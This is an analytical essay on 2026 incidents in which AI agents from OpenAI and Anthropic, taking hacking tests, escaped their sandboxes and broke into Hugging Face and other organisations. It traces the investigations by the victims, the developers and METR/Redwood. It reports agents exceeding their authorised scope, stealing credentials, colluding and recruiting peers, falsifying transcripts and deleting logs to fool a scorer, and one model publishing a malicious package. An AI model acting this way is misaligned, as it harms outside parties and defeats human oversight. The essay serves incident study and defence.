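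OpenAI's agents reached the internet from their sandbox on 8 July. The next day they took over an application that a customer of the cloud computing company Modal had left open to the public, and used it as a base outside OpenAI's network. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the others. On 11 July agents uploaded a dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to return its own secrets. Within 13 hours of first running commands there, they had administrator-level access to several clusters (groups of servers managed together). The agents were looking for the answers to ExploitGym and CyberGym, another hacking test. OpenAI attributes most of this to a research model it used only internally, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model it was testing with reduced safeguards.

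### The victim's evidence

The agents obtained their first secrets from Hugging Face early on a Saturday, and the security team cut off their network access on Monday, 13 July. Three days later, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face credited software that uses a language model to sort security alerts with spotting the compromise. Its technical report of 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, also described failures in handling alerts, according to a summary by the IT company noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Several monitoring systems had produced signals during the attack, but Hugging Face had not treated them as urgent enough, and nobody connected them in time. The company has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its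 response.

The report covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, in some 6,280 groups. Hugging Face could not have reconstructed all of them from its own logs. By noze's daily counts, 28 percent of the actions date from 9 and 10 July, before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. While driving the agents out, Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from the base at Modal. It worked out the agents' commands from these logs and matched them with records from its own servers, according to its account quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

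The agents had administrator rights on the base, so they could have altered the logs there. Hugging Face's own records are a good check on any action that reached its servers. However, the agents had also taken control of some of those servers, and noze lists "cleanup" among their activities on the last day. For what the agents did elsewhere, Hugging Face had only the agents' logs until OpenAI joined the investigation. The base also belonged to neither company, which complicates the chain of custody.

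### Reading the logs with an open-weight model

An analyst who read one action per minute would need more than seven working weeks to read 17,600 actions. Hugging Face used language models and says it did in hours what would usually take days. It first tried commercial models that run on their developers' servers. The models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack code. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, told CNBC that one of these models was Anthropic's Fable 5, according to *New details in the OpenAI Hugging Face hack show how far agents*, a story reposted by Formosa Deportiva.

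Hugging Face then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own machines, so no provider could block the work. This also kept the logs, which contained stolen credentials, inside Hugging Face. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test a model like this before they need it.

Running the model in-house also helped because Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it, and any hosted model it chose might have belonged to the developer responsible. If it had sent the logs to GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have been asking one of the two models involved to explain the attack. Choosing an open-weight model doesn't eliminate this risk, and on 16 July Hugging Face still thought the attacker might have used one. Keeping the analysis in-house prevents the evidence from leaking, but investigators also need a second,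 unrelated model or a person to check the first model's interpretation.

The agents had cut their messages into pieces, compressed them and scrambled them with a key. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face recovered after reproducing the key. GLM-5.2's decoding was easy to check, because a decoded message either makes sense or doesn't. But Hugging Face also used AI to separate real damage from decoys, where a mistake would be much harder to notice.

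### The call from a customer

In its disclosure of 16 July, Hugging Face reported that an autonomous agent system had run the attack from start to finish. It thought the system was built on software for security research. This was close to the truth, since the agents were taking a hacking test. It wrongly suggested that the model was either a hosted one whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight one without restrictions. Hugging Face had not considered that a developer's own test might have got out of control, with no human attacker.

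OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. This was a natural first question, but OpenAI also had reason to ask whether its own agents were responsible. Three weeks earlier, its responders had traced suspicious activity in its network to agents taking ExploitGym, and now Hugging Face was describing an attack by agents that seemed to run on security-research software. OpenAI does not report that anyone checked, and ExploitGym kept running for two more days. Like the FBI in its search for a mole, OpenAI seems to have assumed that the culprit came from another organization.

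OpenAI then found the connection indirectly. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity in the research network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym. The agents responsible were attacking OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI says their activity played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. If they had been less conspicuous, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover what other agents had done the week before.

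### How the records matched

OpenAI's responders discovered that agents had been storing files in an outside account, using a password someone had leaked online. OpenAI identifies the company hosting the account only as "Organization 1". It preserved the files when it removed them from public view, and found Hugging Face credentials among them.

On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke these credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them because of its own breach, and that its investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account. Willison (2026) describes this exchange as the moment OpenAI found out that it was responsible. The account, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging*, is based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.

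Any one of these matches alone could have misled the investigators. Two attackers can steal the same credentials, and anyone who found the leaked password could have used the storage account. Someone who wanted to blame OpenAI could have planted the server's name. But an impostor would have needed to do all of this during the same few days. OpenAI writes that the credentials made it "possible" that both companies were investigating the same incident and that the other two matches supported the connection, which is about right.

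The match was also more convincing because Hugging Face had replaced the credentials before OpenAI asked about them, so it could not have tailored its answer to the question. If either side had reason to hide something, each should have written down its list of stolen credentials, servers and accounts before seeing the other's.

OpenAI would have lost the best link between the two cases if it had deleted the outside files without preserving them. Google took that risk when it asked Linwei Ding to destroy his copies. Hugging Face might have made the connection sooner, but it is unclear when it found the server's name or whether it could tell the server was OpenAI's. If it had published the name on 16 July, OpenAI could have recognised it immediately. But publishing such details also tells an attacker what the victim knows, so sharing them privately with the major AI developers would have been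 safer.

### The two timelines

The intervals below run from the first act listed for each company.

| Stage | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First act | 11 July, 04:38 UTC: agents obtain a server's secrets | 8 July, 00:06 UTC: agents reach the internet |
| Detection | By 13 July, about 2 days later | 19 July, 12:03 UTC, about 11.5 days later |
| Start of containment | By 13 July, about 2 days later | 19 July, 17:37 UTC, almost 12 days later |
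| Attribution to OpenAI's agents | 20 July, about 9 days later | 20 July, about 12 days later |
| First public disclosure | 16 July, about 5 days later | 21 July, about 13 days later |
| Detailed report | 27 July, about 16 days later | 26 August, about 7 weeks later |

OpenAI took much longer to detect the escape than Hugging Face took to detect the intrusion, even without counting the warnings OpenAI had before 8 July. Once OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before it knew who the attacker was, so it could advise its users to replace their access tokens four days before anyone could tell them whose agents had broken in.

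Comparing the two companies' timelines reveals a disagreement about when agents took over the base at Modal. noze, following Hugging Face's report, says they were running commands there as administrators from 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI puts the first command at 08:30 and the first confirmed administrator access at 11:34. But it also reports that agents were sharing instructions for taking over the application at 03:32, which fits Hugging Face's earlier time better. OpenAI's "first" events may be only the earliest ones it could confirm from its records.

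### What OpenAI shut down and what it kept

Hugging Face closed the route into its servers, rebuilt the ones that the agents had taken over and replaced the affected credentials. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that they had used for messages. Later that day, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. It also cut off its agents' access to Artifactory and later removed Artifactory from their research environment.

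OpenAI also wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised, and began rebuilding the cluster, its database and its storage. It describes preserving the files from the outside account but does not mention copying the machines before wiping them, so it may have destroyed evidence. Some evidence was probably already gone. At 17:11 UTC on 19 July, 26 minutes before responders began stopping the runs, workloads and storage that the agents had created were deleted, probably by the agents cleaning up after themselves.

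The flaws that the agents had exploited also needed fixing outside OpenAI, so OpenAI reported them to JFrog. The software developer Willison (2026) notes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, a post named after Hugging Face's report, that the release notes for JFrog's update listed eight flaws credited to OpenAI.

OpenAI took longer to contain the models. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work that used the internal research model or closely related models, and OpenAI had restricted access to the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and of others derived from it, which suggests that the earlier shutdown had been incomplete. Four days later it shut down another saved version that it had missed. A company can suspend an employee by disabling that person's access, but there may be many saved versions of a model and other models derived from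 it. OpenAI needed a full list of these before it could be sure that none was still in use.

OpenAI moved the saved versions to restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations. This was better than deleting them all, because investigators may need to run the model again. GPT-5.6 Sol remained available to customers, and OpenAI argues that the commercial version has instructions and safeguards that were missing from the test. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, its product instructions and software could reduce a model's tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the model on sale, although OpenAI designed the experiments itself.

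### Lawyers and outside experts

OpenAI brought in outside counsel and experts, including the security company CrowdStrike. In a 29 July update to its original statement, OpenAI (2026) said that CrowdStrike had been involved since the early days of the response. Its job was to help validate OpenAI's understanding of what the models had done in OpenAI's network, at Hugging Face and at other companies.

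In the United States, hiring experts through lawyers can help a company keep their work confidential if someone sues. Investigators may write more frankly when they don't expect an opponent to read every draft. But the public has only OpenAI's statement that outside advisers helped to validate "key findings". OpenAI doesn't say which findings CrowdStrike checked or whether CrowdStrike disagreed with any of them.

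Hugging Face also hired outside forensic specialists and reported the breach to law enforcement. When its technical report came out, noze pointed out that independent forensic confirmation was still missing. OpenAI arranged for two outside groups to examine the agents' behaviour: METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. But according to METR (2026), OpenAI set that investigation to cover 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI's call to Hugging Face on 17 July, the alert on 19 July and the matching of records on 20 July all came later. The public therefore has to rely almost entirely on OpenAI for what happened inside the company on those days.

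### Corrections to the first accounts

On 16 July Hugging Face was still assessing whether the breach had affected customer data. By 27 July it could say that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and CyberGym. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, thinks the first notice expressed the right level of certainty for that stage. This seems fair, because Hugging Face had made clear which questions were still open.

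Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that it had checked its published software and found it clean. This was true of the finished packages but easy to misread, because the agents had gained permission to change the source code, according to noze's summary of the later report. OpenAI adds that the agents modified a private code repository and proposed a change on a separate branch, a parallel copy of the code, but the change never reached a release. Noze also says Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised branches. Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI reports that the branch no longer exists. Investigators who look only at the current code will miss changes like this, so they also need a log of what people and programs have deleted.

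OpenAI first described the main model as "an even more capable pre-release model" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). This made it sound as though the breach had happened while OpenAI was testing an upcoming product. In August, OpenAI revised its description, calling the model an internal research prototype, about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, that it had not intended to release.

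It also acknowledged that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. They used one account as their base and another to store files, and only read from the other two. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other*, reported this as a breach of the services themselves. That overstates what happened at Modal, which said its platform was not compromised. The agents had broken into an application that a customer ran there.

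The investigation also revised the number of agents involved. Hugging Face's technical report, as quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, describes "an autonomous AI agent driven by a combination of OpenAI models". Hugging Face naturally concluded that there was one agent, because the attack came through one base and looked like one campaign. OpenAI's records showed many agents in separate test runs. They shared credentials and methods, and some repeated what others had already done. Hugging Face could establish what had happened to its servers, but only OpenAI had the transcripts needed to work out which agent had done what.

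## The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research

Hugging Face had to reconstruct the attack without the agents' transcripts. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, later read about 1,300 of them over six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August 2026. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own, and is the most detailed public account of what the agents did together and why. But agents had falsified parts of some transcripts, and the researchers relied on one of the suspect models to read the transcripts.

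### The terms

METR and OpenAI agreed the terms on 29 July. METR took no fee, which is its policy for risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*. It does accept access and free model use from the companies it examines, and it used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models in this investigation. METR could probably have paid for that itself, since it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, but only OpenAI could provide the transcripts and the interviews with its researchers.

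The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the ExploitGym test had contributed. OpenAI requested the question about ExploitGym and set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. The period began when an agent first became an administrator of Artifactory and ended with the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face.

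OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. In return, the investigators could state at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text did not acknowledge. They wrote that it had not. OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought to 30. The private version contained more than 100, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response.

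On 28 July, the day before the agreement, METR published a post on how outsiders could investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the central questions were what "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. The agreement covered the agents' reasoning but not how training had shaped it, whether the conduct was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned remedies. The investigators therefore did not assess why staff let the run continue on 27 June or why OpenAI restarted its evaluations on 7 July.

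The dates even excluded evidence that the investigators already had. OpenAI's copy of the agents' message board, made on 20 July, contained entries up to 19 July. In it, the investigators could see a later group of agents rediscovering the board and adopting the earlier group's methods, but they did not look into this because it happened after 13 July. For the period before OpenAI wiped Artifactory on 6 July, they saw only one transcript. They had to take OpenAI's word that they were missing no critical steps.

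### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI first provided about 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries from the message board. When the investigators asked for more, it added about 200 transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million entries, which arrived late on the last day. Most of the entries were fragments of files. After grouping them, the investigators counted more than 70,000 messages and files.

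OpenAI had picked the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's systems. This is a sensible way to find attackers, but it can miss agents that helped in less obvious ways. The company under investigation was also choosing the evidence. On their second visit, the investigators checked how much they were missing. They took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an author. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the selected transcripts contained roughly 30 percent of the agents' activity.

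The investigators described this gap in their draft, and OpenAI invited them back a third time. It now used a much simpler rule and provided every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the main board. This came to about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. They repeated their check with 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and identified a likely author for six more, leaving one without an identified author.

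METR concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. One failure in a sample of 100 points to about 99 percent but is also compatible with a true figure of about 95, so METR's wording is slightly too confident. The transcripts cover only a little over 90 percent of the activity because many have missing parts, but that is still a large improvement on 30 percent.

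Other investigators should copy this check. It uses one record to find gaps in another, so they don't have to trust whoever selected the files. But it can't detect a message that someone deleted before OpenAI copied the board. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI made the copy, agents had administrator rights over the servers that ran the board. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but saw none succeed. They thought it unlikely that agents had altered the copy in any important way, but they had no transcripts from 19 July to check.

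The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for instance by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times in between. They tested the method by hiding known times and predicting them. Half of the predictions were within about 12 seconds and 99.8 percent were within five minutes, although the worst was about nine hours off. The test also drew disproportionately on stretches of transcript with many known times. The timeline is accurate enough to show how the attack grew, but not always accurate enough to show which of two agents did something first.

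### What the agents wanted

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Each had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. The developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets cannot be broken into that way. An agent with one of these impossible tasks started the main message board on the evening of 8 July by asking for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using it. About 1,200 had taken part by the end of 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the attackers ran on OpenAI's internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

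METR found that the agents had broken into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the test's scorer worked and how to deceive it. The Decoder had reported in July that they did it to steal solutions to the test. Within hours of the board's creation, agents had worked out how to generate the correct string for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended flaw.

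OpenAI had not switched on any such check. The agents could have submitted the strings they had generated and received full marks.

To measure the motives, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The scorer was clearly important, but the 60 and 30 are rough figures because the investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully and because the categories overlap. For example, an agent might want another agent's records to learn about the scorer.

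The right fix depends on why the agents attacked. Protecting the solutions better could have prevented a repeat if the agents had only been looking for solutions, but it would have done little to stop agents that already had the answers and were trying to fool a scorer. Removing the impossible tasks would help more, since they gave agents a reason to cheat. But the agents could also have reported that their tasks were impossible. Explaining why so many attacked another company instead would partly require examining their training, which the agreement excluded.

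### Recruiters, recruits and one refusal

The agents' chains of thought rule out the most innocent explanation, that they mistook the attack for part of the test. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for awareness that the attack was out of scope. They often found it, and found no agent that thought the attack was an intended part of its task. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined.

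Hundreds of agents collaborated in this case, whereas investigators of an insider breach usually look for one culprit and perhaps a few collaborators. The most active organiser of the early work had the same task as the agent that started the board, but a larger budget. It took over that agent's notes and sent hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this organiser. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face, so stopping the organiser might not have prevented the attack.

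The organiser also appointed recruiters to find agents willing to take part in experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own chances of passing. The recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets, and pressured those that had already seen their correct string, which the agents thought would disqualify them anyway. One agent, KAM1196A, agreed to an experiment and then tried to postpone it by two hours. Another agent told it that it had nothing to lose and that the result would help hundreds of others, and asked it to "please honor commit". KAM1196A decided to go ahead, though the investigators couldn't confirm that it did.

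Asking who benefited, as is natural with a human suspect, would have led investigators away from the recruits, because many of them gave up their own chance of success. It would be more useful to find out who had asked each agent to act and what it had read just before it agreed.

Any agent could post on the board under any name, so names did not prove identity either. On 13 July one agent reported that it had accidentally impersonated another, and 19 agents began to sign messages with cryptographic keys. The investigators at first doubted that each name belonged to a single agent. They became more confident only after tracing messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them.

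The investigators found one agent that refused to take part. It noticed that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, and in METR's paraphrase it concluded, "This is malicious activity, I should avoid it." Some others refused only certain actions. One would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. When an agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person). The agent that vetoed it had itself found the Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the board.

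No agent warned a human. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol search all the transcripts for attempts to do so, and it found between three and six agents that had considered it. One had come across evidence of the breach and wrote, "We can notify? No user." Unlike Robert Hanssen's brother-in-law, who had a supervisor to tell, this agent apparently saw no one it could notify. An agent that had refused to join could have been a very early witness, so OpenAI could give its agents a way to report misconduct to a person and then test whether they use it.

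### Falsified transcripts

In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 percent, an agent made the record show something that did not happen. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed the word "REAL", but the transcript shows the output "SPOOFTEST". Every successful falsification the investigators found was a small and obvious experiment like this.

The agents wanted to deceive a scorer they imagined, and they seldom wrote about deceiving people. At least 20 percent expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, or about half under looser criteria. The intended target matters little to an investigator, because people were reading the same transcripts.

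The true share is probably higher than 7 percent, because the search missed some cases, including one by the agent that had started the main board. METR also could not rule out more serious falsification, which would be harder to notice. It argued that there was a large gap between the crude tests it had found and tampering that left no trace, and that it would have expected to see cases in between. This is a good argument about agents that developed their methods step by step and shared them on a board, but it would be much weaker for an agent that worked alone and had no reason to announce its progress.

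The investigators searched for attempts by the agents to manipulate their own chains of thought and found none. They weren't sure why, since a scorer with the full transcript could have read the reasoning too. This was lucky, because the reasoning next to a false entry often revealed that the entry was false. An agent that expected a human investigator might manipulate its reasoning as well.

Agents also tried to erase evidence. They edited the logs they could reach, but a different system had recorded the transcripts the investigators read. The investigators found no successful deletion up to 13 July. They couldn't say what happened afterwards, when agents gained control of more of OpenAI's systems.

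A transcript is not enough to establish what an agent did if the agent could influence what went into it. Investigators need to compare it with records the agent could not reach. OpenAI could have a separate system record each command as it runs and flag any difference from the transcript. That system would also have to be beyond the agents' control, because these agents had broken out of the environments they were supposed to work in.

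The investigators discovered the successful falsifications only on their third visit, after an earlier search for deception had missed them. If OpenAI had limited the investigation to the original two days, the investigators would probably have treated the transcripts as accurate in their report.

### Using a suspect model as the analyst

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Even if each had only one million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all. So the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's safeguards blocked some of the work until OpenAI turned them off. Other models' safeguards had caused the same problem at Hugging Face.

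These analysis agents made serious mistakes. One left out a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Together, the agents produced well over 1,000 pages, which were often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. METR thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but acknowledged that an investigation of this size would have been impossible in six days without AI.

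GPT-5.6 Sol was also too generous to the agents it was examining. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, and had described it as temporary diagnostics. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the summary might even have been too harsh because the other agents on the board had approved the change, although approval from accomplices did not make the change legitimate.

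The investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. Copies of the model had worked with other agents on an attack they knew was out of bounds. METR also worried that reading so many examples of agents colluding might make the analysis agents more likely to collude.

This weakens some findings more than others. The investigators could check quotations and who wrote each message against the original records. If the model tended to excuse misconduct, its count of 96 falsified transcripts is more likely to be too low than too high. Its reassuring results deserve more doubt, especially the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans. The investigators wrote that their searches could not rule out stronger examples. They also suspected that the model made the agents' teamwork look more impressive than it was, so the accounts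 of large joint projects call for some caution too.

Some precautions that would have helped in the anthrax case would also help here. Investigators could plant transcripts with known misconduct among the real ones, count how many the model reports, and check how honestly it describes them. They could also give a random sample of transcripts to a model from a different developer and have people read part of the same sample. The investigators read some random passages themselves, but they relied on the model to find most of the passages they read closely.

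METR doesn't say whether it could have used another developer's model. OpenAI would have had good reason not to send its transcripts to a competitor, but an open-weight model running on OpenAI's machines would have kept them inside the company, as Hugging Face did with its logs when it used GLM-5.2. Such a model might have made more mistakes than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it would have been less likely to make the same ones.

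### Whether to accept such terms

Critics said that three people were far too few, that OpenAI should not have chosen the dates and questions, and that a report is not independent if the company it concerns can redact it. They also objected that the investigators had no access to the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had shut that model down and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a reasonable safety measure, but it meant nobody could rerun the model under different conditions to see what changed its behaviour. Some critics thought the investigators should have withdrawn when they could not examine how the agents had begun to cooperate.

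The investigators explained why they had been accommodating. METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and it worried that a bad experience might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. It admitted that this had influenced some of its decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but the admission also supports the critics, because readers can't tell which decisions would otherwise have been different.

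Cooperation gave the investigators more access, as OpenAI extended the visit from two days to six and the set of transcripts grew from 80 to 1,300. The investigators had some influence because they could publish the gaps in their evidence if OpenAI did not fill them. But this influence extended only to questions that OpenAI had already agreed to. They could ask for more transcripts from 11 July, but not for an explanation of what OpenAI's staff had done on 17 July, when the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer. An investigator with legal powers could have demanded that explanation.

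The investigators were right to accept the terms, especially since they stated the limits prominently. If they had refused, the public would have had only OpenAI's word for almost everything the agents did inside its network. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) called OpenAI's sharing of data and staff time an "excellent precedent". Although giving outsiders complete transcripts is a good precedent, a company should not decide which dates and questions they may examine.

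AI companies could avoid much of this dispute by agreeing terms with outside investigators before anything goes wrong, when a company cannot yet know which dates it would prefer to leave out of the scope. On 29 July, OpenAI already knew about the warnings in May and June and the attack on its own systems on 19 July.

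## Anthropic's four incidents and its revised explanation

Two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began searching the records of its own hacking tests for anything similar. It found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations without anyone reporting it, and in August it found a fourth unreported case.

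In July Anthropic blamed the break-ins mainly on badly configured tests, because the agents had written that they thought their targets were simulated. Six weeks later it published a second explanation that put much more weight on the models' reasoning and actions. It changed its mind partly because it had rerun the agents with altered evidence, which investigators could not have done with human insiders such as Robert Hanssen or Linwei Ding.

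### Searching the old transcripts

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on Thursday 23 July. Staff saw that some agents might have reached the internet, and they stopped all of the company's hacking tests the same day. By Friday they had found three incidents in a search of 141,006 test runs. This was a much better response than OpenAI's on 27 June, when staff understood much of what the agents were doing and let them continue.

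However, Anthropic did not notify the victims until Monday. The agents had taken credentials, which the victims could have spent the weekend replacing. The two organisations that Anthropic initially reached had not noticed the break-ins.

The search also missed the earliest incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company used AI agents for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose its findings quickly. The agents overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August, while assembling records for METR, and discovered a break-in from January. None of the incidents they already knew about happened before April.

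METR's involvement improved the investigation before METR had read any transcripts, because Anthropic had to check that the records it was handing over were complete. Anthropic had not done this check for its own search.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 percent. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but nothing else as severe.

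Finding the four known incidents again is a useful but limited check. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still have a one in 16 chance of catching all four. People who design a search after studying four incidents are also likely to produce one that finds them. The result also does not rule out milder cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions other tests in which models took advantage of badly configured sandboxes without breaking into anything outside.

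The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents like these systematically and to record which of their tests have a working internet connection. Anthropic had to search hundreds of millions of transcripts partly because it did not know which of its tests had one.

### What the agents did

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. An outside firm, Irregular, built the exercises. The instructions said that the agents had no internet access, which was false, and did not say which systems they were allowed to attack. The agents ran without the safeguards that block hacking in Anthropic's products, and each run took about 10 to 34 hours.

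Anthropic is most worried about the run by Claude Mythos 5. The agent read that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a piece of software that did not yet exist in PyPI, the public software library for the Python programming language, so it decided to publish a malicious package under that name. It needed an email address to open an account, and first tried to find money for a phone number so that it could get one. It eventually used a disposable address and published the package. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that check new packages. One company's system leaked its credentials, and the agent used them to enter that company's live database.

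Claude Opus 4.7 could not solve its exercise and found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It attacked the real company in four runs. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded user data and deleted a user's account.

An internal research model's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model searched for it, concluded that neighbouring machines on the network belonged to other contestants, and broke into a real company's application. It later recognised the company's name and stopped. Anthropic first wrote in September that the model had entered several neighbouring systems, then corrected this to one the next day.

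In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target, which made the exercise impossible. It tried to end the run, but the command for doing so did not work because Anthropic had misconfigured its own software. It tried seven more times, and between attempts it took over an outside party's machine and read one person's personal information.

### The explanation Anthropic gave in July

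On 30 July, Anthropic wrote that the agents had treated real systems as part of the exercise because they believed everything they could reach was simulated. It called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs an agent during a test.

Some evidence supported this explanation. The company had told the agents something false, and hacking exercises are supposed to look realistic. In their chains of thought, the agents repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. The research model, the newest of the three, had stopped when it recognised a real company, and Anthropic took this as a tentative sign that more advanced models behave better.

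But the same account reported that all four Opus 4.7 runs had recognised that their target was real and carried on, so a belief in a simulation could not explain the break-in that Anthropic then considered the most serious in its effects. It also reported that Mythos 5 had written early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". The model then talked itself out of this concern, partly because the systems it saw gave the year as 2026. That was the correct year, but the model took it as proof that someone had staged the systems.

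By the end of August, Anthropic's preliminary view was that the models shared the blame. In September it named two failings in the models, biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing its task even when that could cause harm. Anthropic also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The FBI had made the same kind of mistake when it accepted Hanssen's story that he needed a password-breaking program to connect a printer.

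### Rerunning the agents

Anthropic's researchers tested what had caused the conduct by cutting a transcript off at a chosen point, changing something in it, and having the model continue from there many times. If an agent attacks a system because it believes the system is simulated, evidence that the system is real should make attacks less frequent. If attacks remain just as frequent, they probably have another cause.

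The researchers first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. They showed separate copies of the model each result the original agent had received, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 percent of these results to be signs of a real system, whereas the agent had clearly said so after only 1 percent of its actions during the incident. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers asked the copies about realism and nobody had asked the agent. But the agent had described the results as simulated 72 percent of the time without being asked, so it had not simply ignored the question.

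The researchers then reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit itself to the malicious package. When they added technical details that made the internet look more clearly real, the share of reruns in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent. Yet it went ahead in about 45 percent of reruns whether the evidence pointed to a real system, pointed to a fake one or was left unchanged.

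When the researchers added a line stating that the system was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22 percent of reruns it looked for a simulated place to upload it. This is close to the ordinary meaning of recklessness, since the model went ahead when it knew it might do real harm and stopped only when there was no room for doubt.

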